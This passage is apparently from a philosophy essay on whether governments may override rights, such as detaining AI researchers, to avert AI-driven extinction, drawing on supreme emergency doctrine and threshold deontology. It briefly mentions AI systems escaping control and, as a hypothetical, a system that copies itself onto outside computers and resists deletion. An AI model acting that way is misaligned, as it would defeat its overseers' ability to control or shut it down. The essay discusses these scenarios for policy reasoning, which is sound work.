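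The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think it will transform the economy over decades. Once researchers invent a method, companies still have to build products with it and reorganize work around them. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had barely raised productivity, because factory owners had not yet redesigned their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI without drastic measures, and that such measures would make things much worse if AI does turn out to be a normal technology.

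Their argument holds even if laboratory progress is rapid, because it concerns what happens after an invention. It is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker reason to doubt a sudden catastrophe, since a terrorist can use a new technology without retraining a workforce. Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. A misaligned system might also skip it.

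By 2026 the two camps disagreed less than their slogans suggest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said his framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a note that September, before METR's report, he argued that automating every task in a laboratory would still leave people the work between tasks, where they can provide oversight. But he thought a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successors, could break human control and was a good target for regulation.

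The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to any suggestion that society should not prepare for risks that are insufficiently immediate. It is right about preparation, which is worthwhile even when a danger is uncertain and ten years off, but jailing people requires much better evidence. At the end of 2026, there was good reason to think that a dangerous capability might be a year or two away. The government in the opening example would need evidence that a particular project was about to cause a catastrophe, and there was no public evidence of that.

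### A threat without an enemy

Unlike Nazi Germany, which meant to conquer its neighbors, the forty engineers mean to build a useful product, and if it kills everyone it will kill them too. Philosophers call a danger that nobody intends, such as a pandemic or an accident, a non-antagonistic threat. A misaligned AI system might itself count as an enemy, but the government proposes to lock up the engineers, who are not the system's allies.

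The philosopher Per Sandin asked in 2009 whether the doctrine of supreme emergency covers threats of this kind. In his hypothetical case, the Flu Bug Hatchery, people in a poor part of the world live on small family farms, very close to their pigs and ducks. Flu viruses mutate easily there, and the farms are a source of yearly epidemics. There is compelling evidence that an unusually contagious and deadly virus is emerging on the farms. The Farm People, as Sandin calls them, know nothing about it, and there is no time to educate them. If nobody acts, the virus will kill vast numbers of people around the world and nearly wipe out our own community. The only way to stop it is to do something to the Farm People that is normally forbidden, such as isolating them by force or making them take drugs with gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects.

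Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine applies here. If a community's deepest values depend on its survival, a virus can threaten them as much as an army can. Orend's version applies too, since people struggle to survive any lethal threat. But Sandin thinks neither version is defensible. He points out, against Walzer, that morality has survived the disappearance of many communities throughout history. This objection is weaker against human extinction, which would leave no community where morality could continue.

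A similar case replaces the farmers with AI researchers. Thirty people in a small laboratory are about to train a system with a new method. They have tested the method and believe it is safe. A government has compelling evidence that the system will escape control and kill everyone. It has no time to persuade the researchers, and it can stop them only by locking them up.

The rebuilt case is less convincing than the original, mainly because it has to assume that none of the thirty researchers would be persuaded to stop. Sandin's farmers cannot assess virological evidence in time, but AI researchers are among the people best able to assess evidence about AI. If the government showed them compelling evidence, at least some would probably stop, since they don't want to die either. If it convinced none of them, the government should wonder whether the evidence was compelling, because it is hard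 to believe that ambition or money has blinded all thirty.

Another difference is that the Farm People and their animals may carry the virus, so the danger moves with them. The government could shut down the researchers' data center without touching anyone, and would need to lock the researchers up only if they could quickly start again somewhere else.

On the other hand, the researchers are more responsible for the danger than the farmers are. The farmers keep pigs to feed their families and don't know that this endangers anyone. AI researchers chose their work, usually have other well-paid options, and have heard the warnings. They resemble a careful driver whose car skids toward a pedestrian. She did nothing wrong, but she chose to drive, and many people think that if one of the two must be hurt, it should be her.

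### Who should bear the burden

This matters because Statman would let a government use force only against people responsible for a threat. The company's owners, who chose the project and expect to profit from it, are probably the most responsible, followed by the senior researchers. A junior programmer who maintains the payroll system has little responsibility, and a graduate student whom the police detain because she could in principle repeat the work has none.

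The builders' responsibility also depends on how the catastrophe would happen. They have created the danger themselves if people lose control of their system, but if a terrorist uses it to design a virus, the terrorist is mainly to blame. Kapoor and Narayanan think extraordinary interventions need a stronger justification than ordinary rules. One mark of an extraordinary intervention, in their view, is that it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm. They give the example of restricting a company to stop terrorists.

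The builders dispute that their project is dangerous, so the government can't simply assume that they have lost their rights and that it therefore overrides nothing. A builder who ignores serious warnings has little ground for complaint if the government shuts his project down, but he still has a strong claim to a hearing, because a hearing is how anyone would find out whether he ignored them.

The threat of extinction gives the government an argument that Britain lacked. Britain's bombing was not meant to save the German civilians it killed, but if the engineers' project really would kill everyone, detaining the engineers would save them too. The government could give them that reason, which makes a few months of detention easier to justify. It would do little to justify killing them, since they would not survive to benefit.

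### What measures remain

A supreme emergency requires that no reasonable alternative remains. In the autumn of 2026, several remained that governments had hardly tried. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on recursive self-improvement and controls on the pace of development. Such a law could cost companies a great deal of money, but it would not send anyone to prison without trial.

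Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

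The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that his group modeled a median postponement of only two to three days, which he considered a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Someone who wants to override rights could cite this figure. A company that says it takes the danger seriously gave up six weeks in a fierce race, which gained humanity only a few days. If voluntary restraint achieves so little, they could argue, the government may have to use force.

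But the same modeling predicts longer delays from other measures. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimated that this would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Even a 14-day wait, which Anthropic adopted as an experiment, would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively if companies kept to it throughout. These are medians with wide uncertainty, from a group whose model had just failed to anticipate the speed of progress. Still, they suggest that the six-week delay achieved little because it held up only one stage of one company's work, not because gentle measures are useless.

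The figure also weakens the case for jailing engineers. If delaying one company hardly matters because research and competitors carry on, then removing forty people from one company may hardly matter either. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Detaining people in California does not bring a government closer to a treaty with China. Detention would help most if a few people had a secret that nobody else was close to discovering, which is rare in a field where rivals are months apart.

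Amodei thinks a full pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Their dispute matters to whether violating rights would be a last resort, as the demand for unconditional surrender did in Walzer's discussion of Hiroshima. If a government could end the danger by negotiating a pause but refuses because it wants to win the race, it cannot claim that locking up engineers is necessary. Its claim is stronger if China would go ahead whatever anyone offered. Nobody can know whether negotiation would work without a serious attempt at it.

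Kapoor and Narayanan would put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software, and track dangerous materials. These measures restrict AI companies very little and also protect people against attackers who don't use AI. They help much less against a system that could kill everyone, because recovery from extinction is impossible. But they weaken the case for overriding rights to prevent misuse, the danger that ordinary policing and public health can most often address.

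### Whether the remedy could be a worse disaster

Walzer keeps one limit even in a supreme emergency, which is that the remedy must not cause a still worse disaster. He doesn't explain how a leader could know whether it would. Sandin recalls that the scientists who built the atomic bomb seriously considered whether it might set off a chain reaction in the earth's atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it could not. But governments in an emergency are frightened and short of time, and they probably judge consequences less well than usual.

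Even if nothing is worse than extinction, a government trying to prevent it could exceed this limit, because extinction is not certain and the remedy brings dangers of its own. The most serious danger is that emergency rule becomes permanent. A state that detains researchers, watches every large computer and controls what scientists may publish has much of what it needs for a despotism. Despots have usually depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can desert them, but sufficiently capable AI might make these people unnecessary.

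Anyone who thinks that permanent loss of control to AI is grave enough for a supreme emergency also has to take seriously the possibility of permanent subjection to a human government. If the first is a catastrophe because people could never regain their freedom, the second is a catastrophe for the same reason.

How permanent despotism compares with extinction depends on the disagreement that Torres describes. On an equivalence view, extinction does no further harm once everyone is dead, while a cruel despotism harms new people in every generation and could eventually be worse. On a further-loss view, extinction is usually worse, unless life under the despotism is so bad that it would be better if nobody lived it. In an invented example, sweeping emergency powers lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raise the chance of permanent despotism by two. They do more good than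 harm only if the despotism is less than half as bad as extinction.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that controls on dangerous AI would permanently expand government power over what people may build, publish and research. They expect the controls to need constant renewal, because the techniques are widely known and other developers catch up within months. They contrast this with encryption software, whose export the United States once restricted. The government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but courts and officials later undid the restrictions.

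The danger of despotism depends heavily on whether the controls also bind the government. A government that stops everyone from building advanced AI, itself included, gives up the technology that would make its rule hardest to overthrow. If it instead jails private researchers and continues the work in its own laboratories, it keeps that technology and removes its competitors. Much of the original danger would also remain, since a system can escape from a government laboratory too.

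Time limits matter for the same reason. Britain kept bombing German cities long after the emergency Walzer recognized had ended. A government that detains AI engineers should be able to say what would lead to their release, such as a tested method of controlling the system or an agreement that binds its rivals. If their release depends on people forgetting how to build the system, they will never be released.

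## How threshold deontology lets consequences override a right

The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended rights so strict that he considered taxes on earnings on a par with forced labor. But in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he left open whether people may violate a constraint to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists answer that they may, once the harm is bad enough. Walzer applies a similar idea to war, but threshold deontology covers constraints in general, including the constraint against locking up people who have broken no law.

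### Below and above the threshold

The legal philosopher Michael Moore, a leading defender of the view, compares a constraint to a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Cook (2017) uses the image in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* to explain how a threshold works. The water is the harm that will happen if people respect the constraint. It can rise for a long time without affecting the land below, but it spills over once it passes the top of the dam.

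Suppose the threshold for torturing an innocent person is 1,000 lives. An official who could save 900 people by torturing him must not do it, and she does nothing wrong by letting them die. Below the threshold, she acts exactly as an absolutist would, who thinks no consequences can justify breaking the constraint against torture. Moore sets the threshold for torture so high that he thinks almost all, and perhaps all, of a real interrogator's decisions fall below it.

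If torture would save 1,500 people, the official may go ahead, and on some versions of threshold deontology she must. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), by Moore and the view's best-known critic, Larry Alexander, leaves open whether from then on she should simply do whatever has the best results or still give extra weight to the harm she inflicts herself.

The victim keeps his right even when the stakes are above the threshold. Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, shows this with two people who each save a net 10,000 lives. Claudia, a rich entrepreneur, gives a million dollars to a charity. Janik has to stop a bomb that will kill 10,001 people, but someone has hidden the detonator inside an innocent bystander, whom Janik must kill to reach it. We admire Claudia if she is delighted, but we think something is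 wrong with Janik if he is.

Johnson thinks Janik should feel "tragic-remorse", the philosopher Stephen de Wijze's term for the guilt and anguish of someone who knows that the terrible thing he did was necessary, and will often owe reparations. Cook agrees that someone who tortures an innocent person to save a city should apologize or make amends, but thinks this is because the act is still partly wrong, even though it is right overall. Johnson denies that it is wrong at all and says amends are owed because it compromised the victim's dignity. A jailed engineer would gain little from a minister's remorse, so for a government the apology and the compensation matter more.

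### Fixed, additive, multiplicative and sliding thresholds

A threshold can take several forms. In these formulas, *b* is the number of people an act saves, *h* is the number it kills, and the figure of 1,000 is invented:

- **Fixed:** the act is permissible only if *b* > 1,000.
- **Additive:** the act is permissible only if *b* − *h* > 1,000.
- **Multiplicative:** the act is permissible only if *b* ÷ *h* > 1,000.
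- **Sliding scale:** the act is permissible only if *b* > *T*(*w*), where *w* is the seriousness of the wrong and the threshold *T* rises with it.

The additive and multiplicative versions come from the legal scholars Eyal Zamir and Barak Medina, who wanted to build moral constraints into cost-benefit analysis. If the act kills only one person, the first three formulas give almost the same answer. They come apart when it kills many:

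| Act | Fixed | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 1 to save 1,500 | Permitted | Permitted (1,499) | Permitted (1,500) |
| Kill 10 to save 5,000 | Permitted | Permitted (4,990) | Forbidden (500) |
| Kill 4,500 to save 5,000 | Permitted | Forbidden (500) | Forbidden (1.1) |

The fixed version looks worst here because its threshold stays the same however many people the act kills. The additive version does better, but it would still allow a government to kill a million people to save 1,002,000. The multiplicative version avoids this by requiring that the act save another thousand lives for each additional victim.

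However, the multiplicative version has its own problem at the scale of human extinction. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, imagines someone who would kill ten innocent people only to save ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. By the same ratio, this person could not use an atomic bomb that killed ten million people, even to save the human race of seven billion, because the ratio would be only 700 to 1. Wonnell thinks this may be the wrong answer, and that no linear formula fits both cases.

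On the sliding scale, the threshold is higher for worse wrongs. The philosopher Samantha Brennan, whom Cook quotes, points out that far less has to be at stake to justify punching someone in the nose than to justify killing him. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the threshold is *T*(*w*) = 1,000 × *w* lives, where *w* is 1 for torturing a person and 0.001 for forbidding an engineer to publish a dangerous design. Torture is then justified only if more than 1,000 lives are at stake, and the ban on publishing only if more than one is.

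The ban has a lower threshold because it takes much less from the engineer. She can still work, see her family and criticize the government, and if the ban turns out to be a mistake, the government can lift it and pay her for lost earnings. Torture attacks a person's body and mind, and nobody can undo it. Detention without trial falls between them, and its threshold should rise with its length, because ten years in a cell is a far greater wrong than a week.

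If detaining the engineers were certain to prevent an otherwise certain extinction, every one of these formulas would permit it. Eight billion lives divided among forty engineers is 200 million per engineer, and no threshold deontologist has proposed a threshold anywhere near that high. The choice of formula matters much more when the catastrophe is only probable.

### Alexander's objections

Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) argues against threshold deontology, partly because any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold for torture is 1,000 lives, why not 900 or 2,000? Anthony Ellis made a similar point in 1992 with an example in which terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on it and will blow it up unless we murder someone. Threshold deontologists agree that we may not commit the murder to save one passenger, and would probably agree that we may do it to save all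 400. The murder must then become permissible at some number in between. Ellis thinks that any choice of number would be arbitrary, because there is no common scale for weighing the wrongness of murder against the value of the lives saved.

Alexander also describes cases close to the threshold, which he sets at 100 lives for torture. A terrorist has hidden 99 hostages near a bomb. The police have his innocent mother and believe he would give in if they tortured her. To reach the threshold, they trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, where he cannot escape in time. Endangering him brings the total to 100, which makes torturing the mother permissible. An official who wanted the power to detain engineers might likewise be tempted to let a danger grow until it reached the threshold.

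In another of his cases, 100 hostages are held at separate sites, and the police start torturing the mother. Her son reveals where one hostage is. Only 99 are still in danger, so it seems the police have to stop. They would then have tortured a woman to save one person, which the threshold was meant to forbid.

Cook reasonably answers the wheelchair case by arguing that luring the man into danger is itself a wrong, because the police use him to make the torture permissible. Saving a hundred lives is just enough to justify the torture, so it cannot also justify the luring. Cook accepts that saving a million lives could justify both.

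His answer to the case of the separate sites is less satisfactory. He says that the police should continue because saving all 100 hostages justifies the whole course of torture. But he adds that if the son stops talking after revealing where fifty of them are, the torture was never permissible. The police therefore cannot know at the start whether they may torture him, because that depends on how much he eventually reveals. A government that detains people to prevent a catastrophe would often have the same problem.

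Neither case does much to weaken an argument from extinction, because both depend on the number of lives at stake being almost exactly at the threshold. The objection that the threshold is arbitrary applies more widely.

### Whether thresholds are arbitrary

The problem of the missing number is easily overstated. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men plainly are. Similarly, it could be clear that saving two lives does not justify torture and that saving a billion does, even if no exact number separates the two cases. Alexander's deeper worry is that deontologists have no reason to accept a threshold of any size, except to avoid embarrassing examples.

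Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, replies that a single principle applies throughout, namely that the most stringent obligation wins. On this account, the threshold is the point at which the duty to prevent deaths becomes more stringent than the duty not to torture, rather than something added to rescue the theory. But Moore recognizes that the account still needs a non-circular explanation of what makes one duty more stringent than another. Until it has one, Ellis's question about the missing scale remains unanswered.

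Johnson tries to derive the threshold from respect for persons, which is the usual basis for constraints. The bystander has dignity, but so do the 10,001 people the bomb will kill. She argues that Janik respects them only if he takes them seriously in deciding what to do, and that he doesn't take them seriously if no number of them could change his decision. She still puts the threshold well above one life, because actively harming someone disrespects them much more than allowing harm does.

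An absolutist could answer that the 10,001 people do affect what Janik must do. He has to warn them, help them escape and risk his own life for them if necessary, and the only thing he may not do for them is kill an innocent person. Johnson needs to show that this doesn't respect them enough. If she can, she has given deontologists a reason of their own to accept some threshold, though she admits that her argument doesn't show where that threshold is.

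Cook goes furthest toward locating the threshold, which he treats as a range instead of a single point. If the range for murder ran from 50 to 100 lives, murder would be forbidden below 50, optional within the range, and required above 100. This fits the way people become unsure of their judgment as the numbers rise, but it means Cook has to justify two boundaries instead of one. He would find both by asking people about many hypothetical cases and averaging their answers separately for each culture. He doesn't consider this method arbitrary, because the theory is meant to systematize common moral judgment.

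Alexander wrote in 2008 that even if nearly everyone agreed on a threshold of 56 lives, he would want a deeper explanation of why their agreement settled the matter. Relying on agreement also raises a political difficulty, because majority opinion is one of the things rights protect people against. If the average view sets the threshold for detaining engineers, nearly all the people setting it will be in no danger of detention.

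### Whether the view is still deontology

The philosopher Saul Smilansky objects that threshold deontologists have misnamed their theory. Suppose terrorists will destroy a major city unless the government punishes an innocent man. Smilansky grants that punishing him might be the right decision, but he thinks nobody can make that decision as a deontologist. He considers a person who follows constraints in some cases and consequences in others a pluralist, and he thinks the word "deontology" should be kept for absolutists.

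Cook replies that the two kinds of consideration differ greatly in weight. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that one may kill an innocent person only to prevent some very large evil, such as the deaths of fifty people. Cook takes this to mean that the constraint weighs about fifty times as much as a single life, and he accepts that a theory with low thresholds would not count as deontology. He also points out that overriding the constraint after the threshold has been passed still wrongs the victim, who is owed something as a result.

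Much of this dispute is about whether to call the view deontology or pluralism, which matters little to a prisoner held under it. Alexander and Moore raise a related but more substantial worry, that a sliding scale may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to harm the agent causes. If so, a constraint is only a heavily weighted consideration, and large enough numbers will always outweigh it. Threshold deontologists can hardly deny this, since it is what they mean by a threshold. They can reply that the weight is very heavy, and that the victim has a claim afterwards that an ordinary burden would not give him.

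### How many lives people require

Cook had no survey to rely on, but psychologists and philosophers have since tested something close to his proposal. For *Beyond killing one to save five* (2023), Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In their first study, 110 people each read one version of a story in which Harry can save a group from a terrorist attack only if Robert, a bystander, is killed. In one version, he can save the group only if 99 people are killed. Participants rated whether Harry should save the group, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

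When Harry had to kill 99 people to save 100, the average rating was −2.2, and 27 percent of people were in favor. When he had to kill one person to save two, the average was close to zero, and 48 percent were in favor. When he had to kill one person to save 100, the average was 2.2, and 80 percent were in favor.

Absolutists would refuse and consequentialists would agree in every version, so neither group can explain the rise from 48 to 80 percent. The rise suggests that roughly a third of people have a threshold between two lives and a hundred. But each version had only 26 to 30 readers, so the percentages could be off by 15 points or more. And because each person saw only one version, the study did not measure anyone's threshold.

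In the next study, with 135 people, Ryazanov and colleagues tested whether the ratio or the difference between lives saved and lives taken matters by keeping the ratio at two to one and varying the numbers. Forty-nine percent of people favored killing one person to save two, 48 percent favored killing ten to save twenty, and 59 percent favored killing a hundred to save two hundred. The differences were not statistically significant. This favors a multiplicative threshold over an additive one, at least for small numbers, though a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

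Ryazanov and colleagues then repeated the test on 129 people with a more detailed story. Bob can stop a stray missile from hitting a house by firing a rocket, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. This time 80 percent favored killing one person to save two, and the figures for the larger numbers were similar. The researchers link the increase to the concrete detail. It might also reflect a distinction that many deontologists think matters: Harry's plan requires Robert's death, whereas Bob's rocket would work just as well if the field were empty.

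These results are awkward for Cook because he needs high thresholds to answer Smilansky but would set them by popular opinion. About half of the people who read Harry's story would kill one person to save two, and changing the story raised that share to four in five. A government that relied on such surveys could get a low threshold by choosing how to describe the case.

### Absolutists

Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but he took it to mean that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perish, which would be a smaller loss. Absolutists who follow him accept that doing right will sometimes have terrible results. They think a person is not a resource that others may use up, no matter how many people are in need or how badly. Many also think that each of us is responsible first for what we do ourselves, so if a terrorist kills hostages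 after an official refuses to torture, the killing is the terrorist's act and not the official's.

The usual objection to absolutism is that it shows too much concern for one's own moral purity, and this objection is strongest when everyone will otherwise die. One can reject absolutism and still strongly oppose torture, as McMahan (2008) does in *Torture in Principle and in Practice*. He thinks the case against torture cannot plausibly be absolutist.

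Other philosophers have tried to avoid the choice. Elizabeth Anscombe held that a decent person would not even consider violating a moral norm to avert a disaster. Bernard Williams thought that situations of moral horror lie beyond morality and that we just act in them, much as Orend says of a desperate country. Neither view is much help to a government that has to decide in advance what its police may do, because the government must consider the matter and give reasons.

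### People who deny that harms add up

The argument from extinction gets much of its force from the eight billion lives at stake, but some philosophers deny that numbers matter in this way. John Taurek argued in 1977 that harms to different people do not add up. If five people die, each loses one life, and nobody suffers a loss five times as large. On this view, a threshold of 1,000 lives makes no sense, because 1,000 deaths are not a bigger harm than one.

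Few deontologists accept Taurek's view that the number of deaths doesn't matter. Alexander and Moore point out that if a runaway trolley were heading for one worker, Taurek would have no reason to object to someone who diverted it toward five. But if he is right, the number of deaths doesn't strengthen the government's argument. If it may not detain the engineers to save one life, it may not detain them to save eight billion. The government could avoid this result only by treating the end of humanity as a loss beyond the individual deaths, as Walzer does with the destruction of a community.

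Brennan, more moderately, allows harms to be added up, but only if each person counted has enough at stake and at least one of them stands to lose as much as the victim. No number of minor headaches could therefore justify a murder. Cook objects that this rule would also forbid removing one person's arm to save a million people's thumbs. Even if Cook is right, extinction easily meets both conditions, since everyone who would die has more to lose than an engineer facing six months in jail.

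### When the victim would die too

Extinction would also kill the engineers, which changes the answer for some of these philosophers. Taurek objects to trading one person's loss against other people's gains. The objection does not apply to an engineer whose detention saves his own life, because the same person suffers the loss and gets the benefit.

Whether absolutists would let a government detain engineers to stop a project depends on what their constraint forbids. Some absolutists object above all to using people, which means getting a good result through someone's body, labor or talents without consent. A government that locks up engineers to stop a project does not use them in this sense, since it would be just as safe if they had never existed. These philosophers would therefore judge the detention largely by its consequences, with no need for a threshold. But if the government tortured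 an engineer to learn where the company had hidden a copy of the system, it would be using him, and they would forbid this even if he would survive and everyone would otherwise die. Detaining him to frighten other companies would also be using him.

Absolutists divide differently over killing. In a standard example, the people in a lifeboat will all starve unless they kill and eat one of their group. Some deontologists permit this because the killing only hastens a death that was about to happen anyway. Those who object to using people forbid it because the survivors use the victim's body to stay alive. If the government shot an engineer to stop the AI project, it would not be using him in this way. Whether the shooting merely hastened his death would depend on how soon the AI system would otherwise have killed him.

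Wonnell warns against giving officials power on the theory that people would have waived their rights at some earlier stage. He suggests that the idea of inalienable rights is often a practical expression of this fear. His warning applies to the argument that the government does the engineers no wrong by detaining them because they would agree to it if they understood the danger. Most of the forty engineers in the opening example think the system will be safe, so most would presumably refuse if asked.

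## What happens to a threshold when the catastrophe is only probable

A threshold of 1,000 lives is easy to apply when an official knows that 1,500 people will die unless she acts. Governments don't know anything like this about AI. At best, they can estimate the chance of extinction and guess how much some measure would lower it.

The obvious solution is to multiply lives by probability, as consequentialists do. With 8.2 billion people alive, a measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million counts as saving 8,200 lives. That would easily exceed a threshold of 1,000 expected lives for detaining an innocent person.

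An official can also easily claim a reduction of one in a million. Suppose the AI company in the opening example employs a cook. The official argues that without her lunches the engineers will work slightly more slowly, which gives safety researchers slightly more time and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. The government may then lock up the cook. It could do so even if the reduction were one in eight million, which would still save 1,025 lives in expectation.

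### Adding future generations

The sum grows enormously if it includes people who would live later. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, because so many people could live in it. In their smallest scenario, humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century. In a much larger one, people settle the Milky Way. The table applies two of their figures to the cook:

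| Who counts | Number of lives | Expected lives saved by a one-in-a-million reduction | Reduction that reaches 1,000 expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 8,200 | 1 in 8.2 million |
| Everyone, if humanity stays on Earth | 10^14 | 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Everyone, if humanity settles the Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^30 | 1 in 10^33 |

The Milky Way scenario dominates the sum even for someone who thinks it very unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a person who gives it a one in ten thousand chance must still add 10^32 expected lives. On this reasoning, the government could also lock up the cook's hairdresser, since nobody can show that her effect on the chance of extinction is smaller than one in 10^29.

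The 8,200 expected lives of people alive today are enough to meet the threshold for jailing the cook, even if we don't count future people, perhaps because someone who never exists has no complaint.

### Changing what counts toward the threshold

A threshold deontologist could keep counting expected lives and accept the result, which is less absurd than it looks. Suppose a million companies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Together they create a 63 percent chance of extinction. If the government could remove that risk only by detaining one innocent person at each company, many threshold deontologists would agree to the million detentions. It is hard to see how they could do so while objecting to each individual detention.

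The trade is good only if the million estimates are right, though, and nobody can estimate a cook's effect on human extinction that precisely. Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If the threshold were 100 million expected lives, the government could detain the cook only if doing so lowered the chance of extinction by about 1.2 percentage points, so the cook would go free. But the government also could not detain one person to save 50 million people from certain death, which almost any threshold deontologist would allow.

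Another option is to require a minimum probability of catastrophe, say 10 percent. This rules out far-fetched dangers, but it doesn't protect the cook. The chance of extinction might be 10 percent if she keeps cooking and 9.9999 percent if she doesn't. This meets the requirement, even though detaining her would lower the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points.

It makes more sense to require that the act itself reduce the risk by a minimum amount, say one percentage point. The government then could not detain the cook, but it could still detain the engineers if that would lower the chance of extinction from 10 to 7 percent. An official might try to get around the rule by detaining the cook and the engineers as a single measure, which lowers the chance by 3.0001 points. To prevent this, the rule has to apply to each person separately, based on how much less the plan would reduce the risk if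 the government left that person out. Leaving out the cook would make a difference of only 0.0001 points, while leaving out an engineer who could finish the system alone would make the plan fail.

This rule has a troubling result in the case of the million companies, because it forbids every one of the detentions that together would remove a 63 percent chance of extinction. In practice, a government could regulate the companies instead. But if detention were the only way to remove the danger, the rule would be wrong.

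The government might also have to show that its probabilities are well supported. Statisticians know from counts of deaths and miles ridden that a cyclist has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of dying on a 35-mile ride. No comparable data support the figure for the cook.

Greaves and MacAskill answer a similar objection to their own estimates. They concede that there is little objective evidence to determine the numbers, but they think some numbers are still unreasonable and that it is irrational to prefer a gamble merely because its odds are better known. But they are writing mainly about how to spend money, where a donor who acts on a hunch may waste her donation. Because the cook loses her freedom, she can fairly demand a reason that she or her lawyer could test.

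This requirement must not be too strict, because a government that had to wait for a record of past extinctions could never act. The government could instead rely on evidence of how the catastrophe would happen, such as tests in which the company's system copied itself onto outside computers and resisted attempts to delete it.

A minimum reduction and a demand for evidence work best together. An official who needs a full percentage point could otherwise just claim one.

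### The skier

Some philosophers have applied a probability threshold to a different doubt, about whether a constraint protects a particular person. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. If he is, he is a murderer and we may shoot him, but otherwise he is innocent, and an absolutist holds that we must never intentionally kill an innocent person.

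An absolutist who insisted on certainty could hardly ever use force, since we are almost never certain of anyone's guilt. It seems more sensible to shoot if we are sure enough, say 95 percent, that the skier is a murderer.

Smith and Jackson object that this leads to paradox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two skiers are on separate slopes and each is 96 percent likely to be a murderer. We may shoot either one. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that both are murderers is only 92 percent (0.96 × 0.96), so apparently we may not shoot both. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) raises the same kind of paradox, in which each of two acts is permissible but doing both is not.

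Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) reply convincingly in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that the constraint is based on what an individual is entitled to object to. A skier can object to being shot without enough evidence against him, but not to a lack of evidence against somebody else. If we have enough evidence against each of two skiers, neither can object to our shooting both.

Criminal courts rely on something like this. If a court convicts forty defendants, each 95 percent likely to be guilty, it probably convicts about two innocent people, and the chance that all forty are guilty is only 13 percent. Most people still think the court may convict each defendant if the evidence against that defendant is good enough. The same reasoning supports the cook, who can object that her own detention achieves almost nothing. The government can't answer her objection by citing how much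 it gains from detaining the engineers.

The engineers' case differs from the skier's in that nobody suspects the engineers of meaning harm. The doubt is about whether their project is dangerous, so if it is safe, the government has jailed all forty people for nothing, not just two of them.

### The cost of ignoring small probabilities, and of obeying them

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why any treatment of small probabilities is likely to have some unpleasant consequence. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of ten years. This seems a good trade, so she accepts. He then offers a hundred years for another tiny loss of probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of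 working, and she dies that night.

Every trade looked good, but together they were terrible. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of how to value risky options must have one of three flaws:

- It is reckless: it gives up a sure benefit, however great, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one.
- It is timid: it sometimes refuses even a slight drop in probability, however much larger the benefit becomes.
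- It is non-transitive: it may rank A above B and B above C, yet not rank A above C.

Counting expected lives is reckless if there is no limit to how many lives can count. Recklessness also leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any certain finite benefit. An official who reasoned this way could justify detaining anyone by imagining an infinite benefit that might follow.

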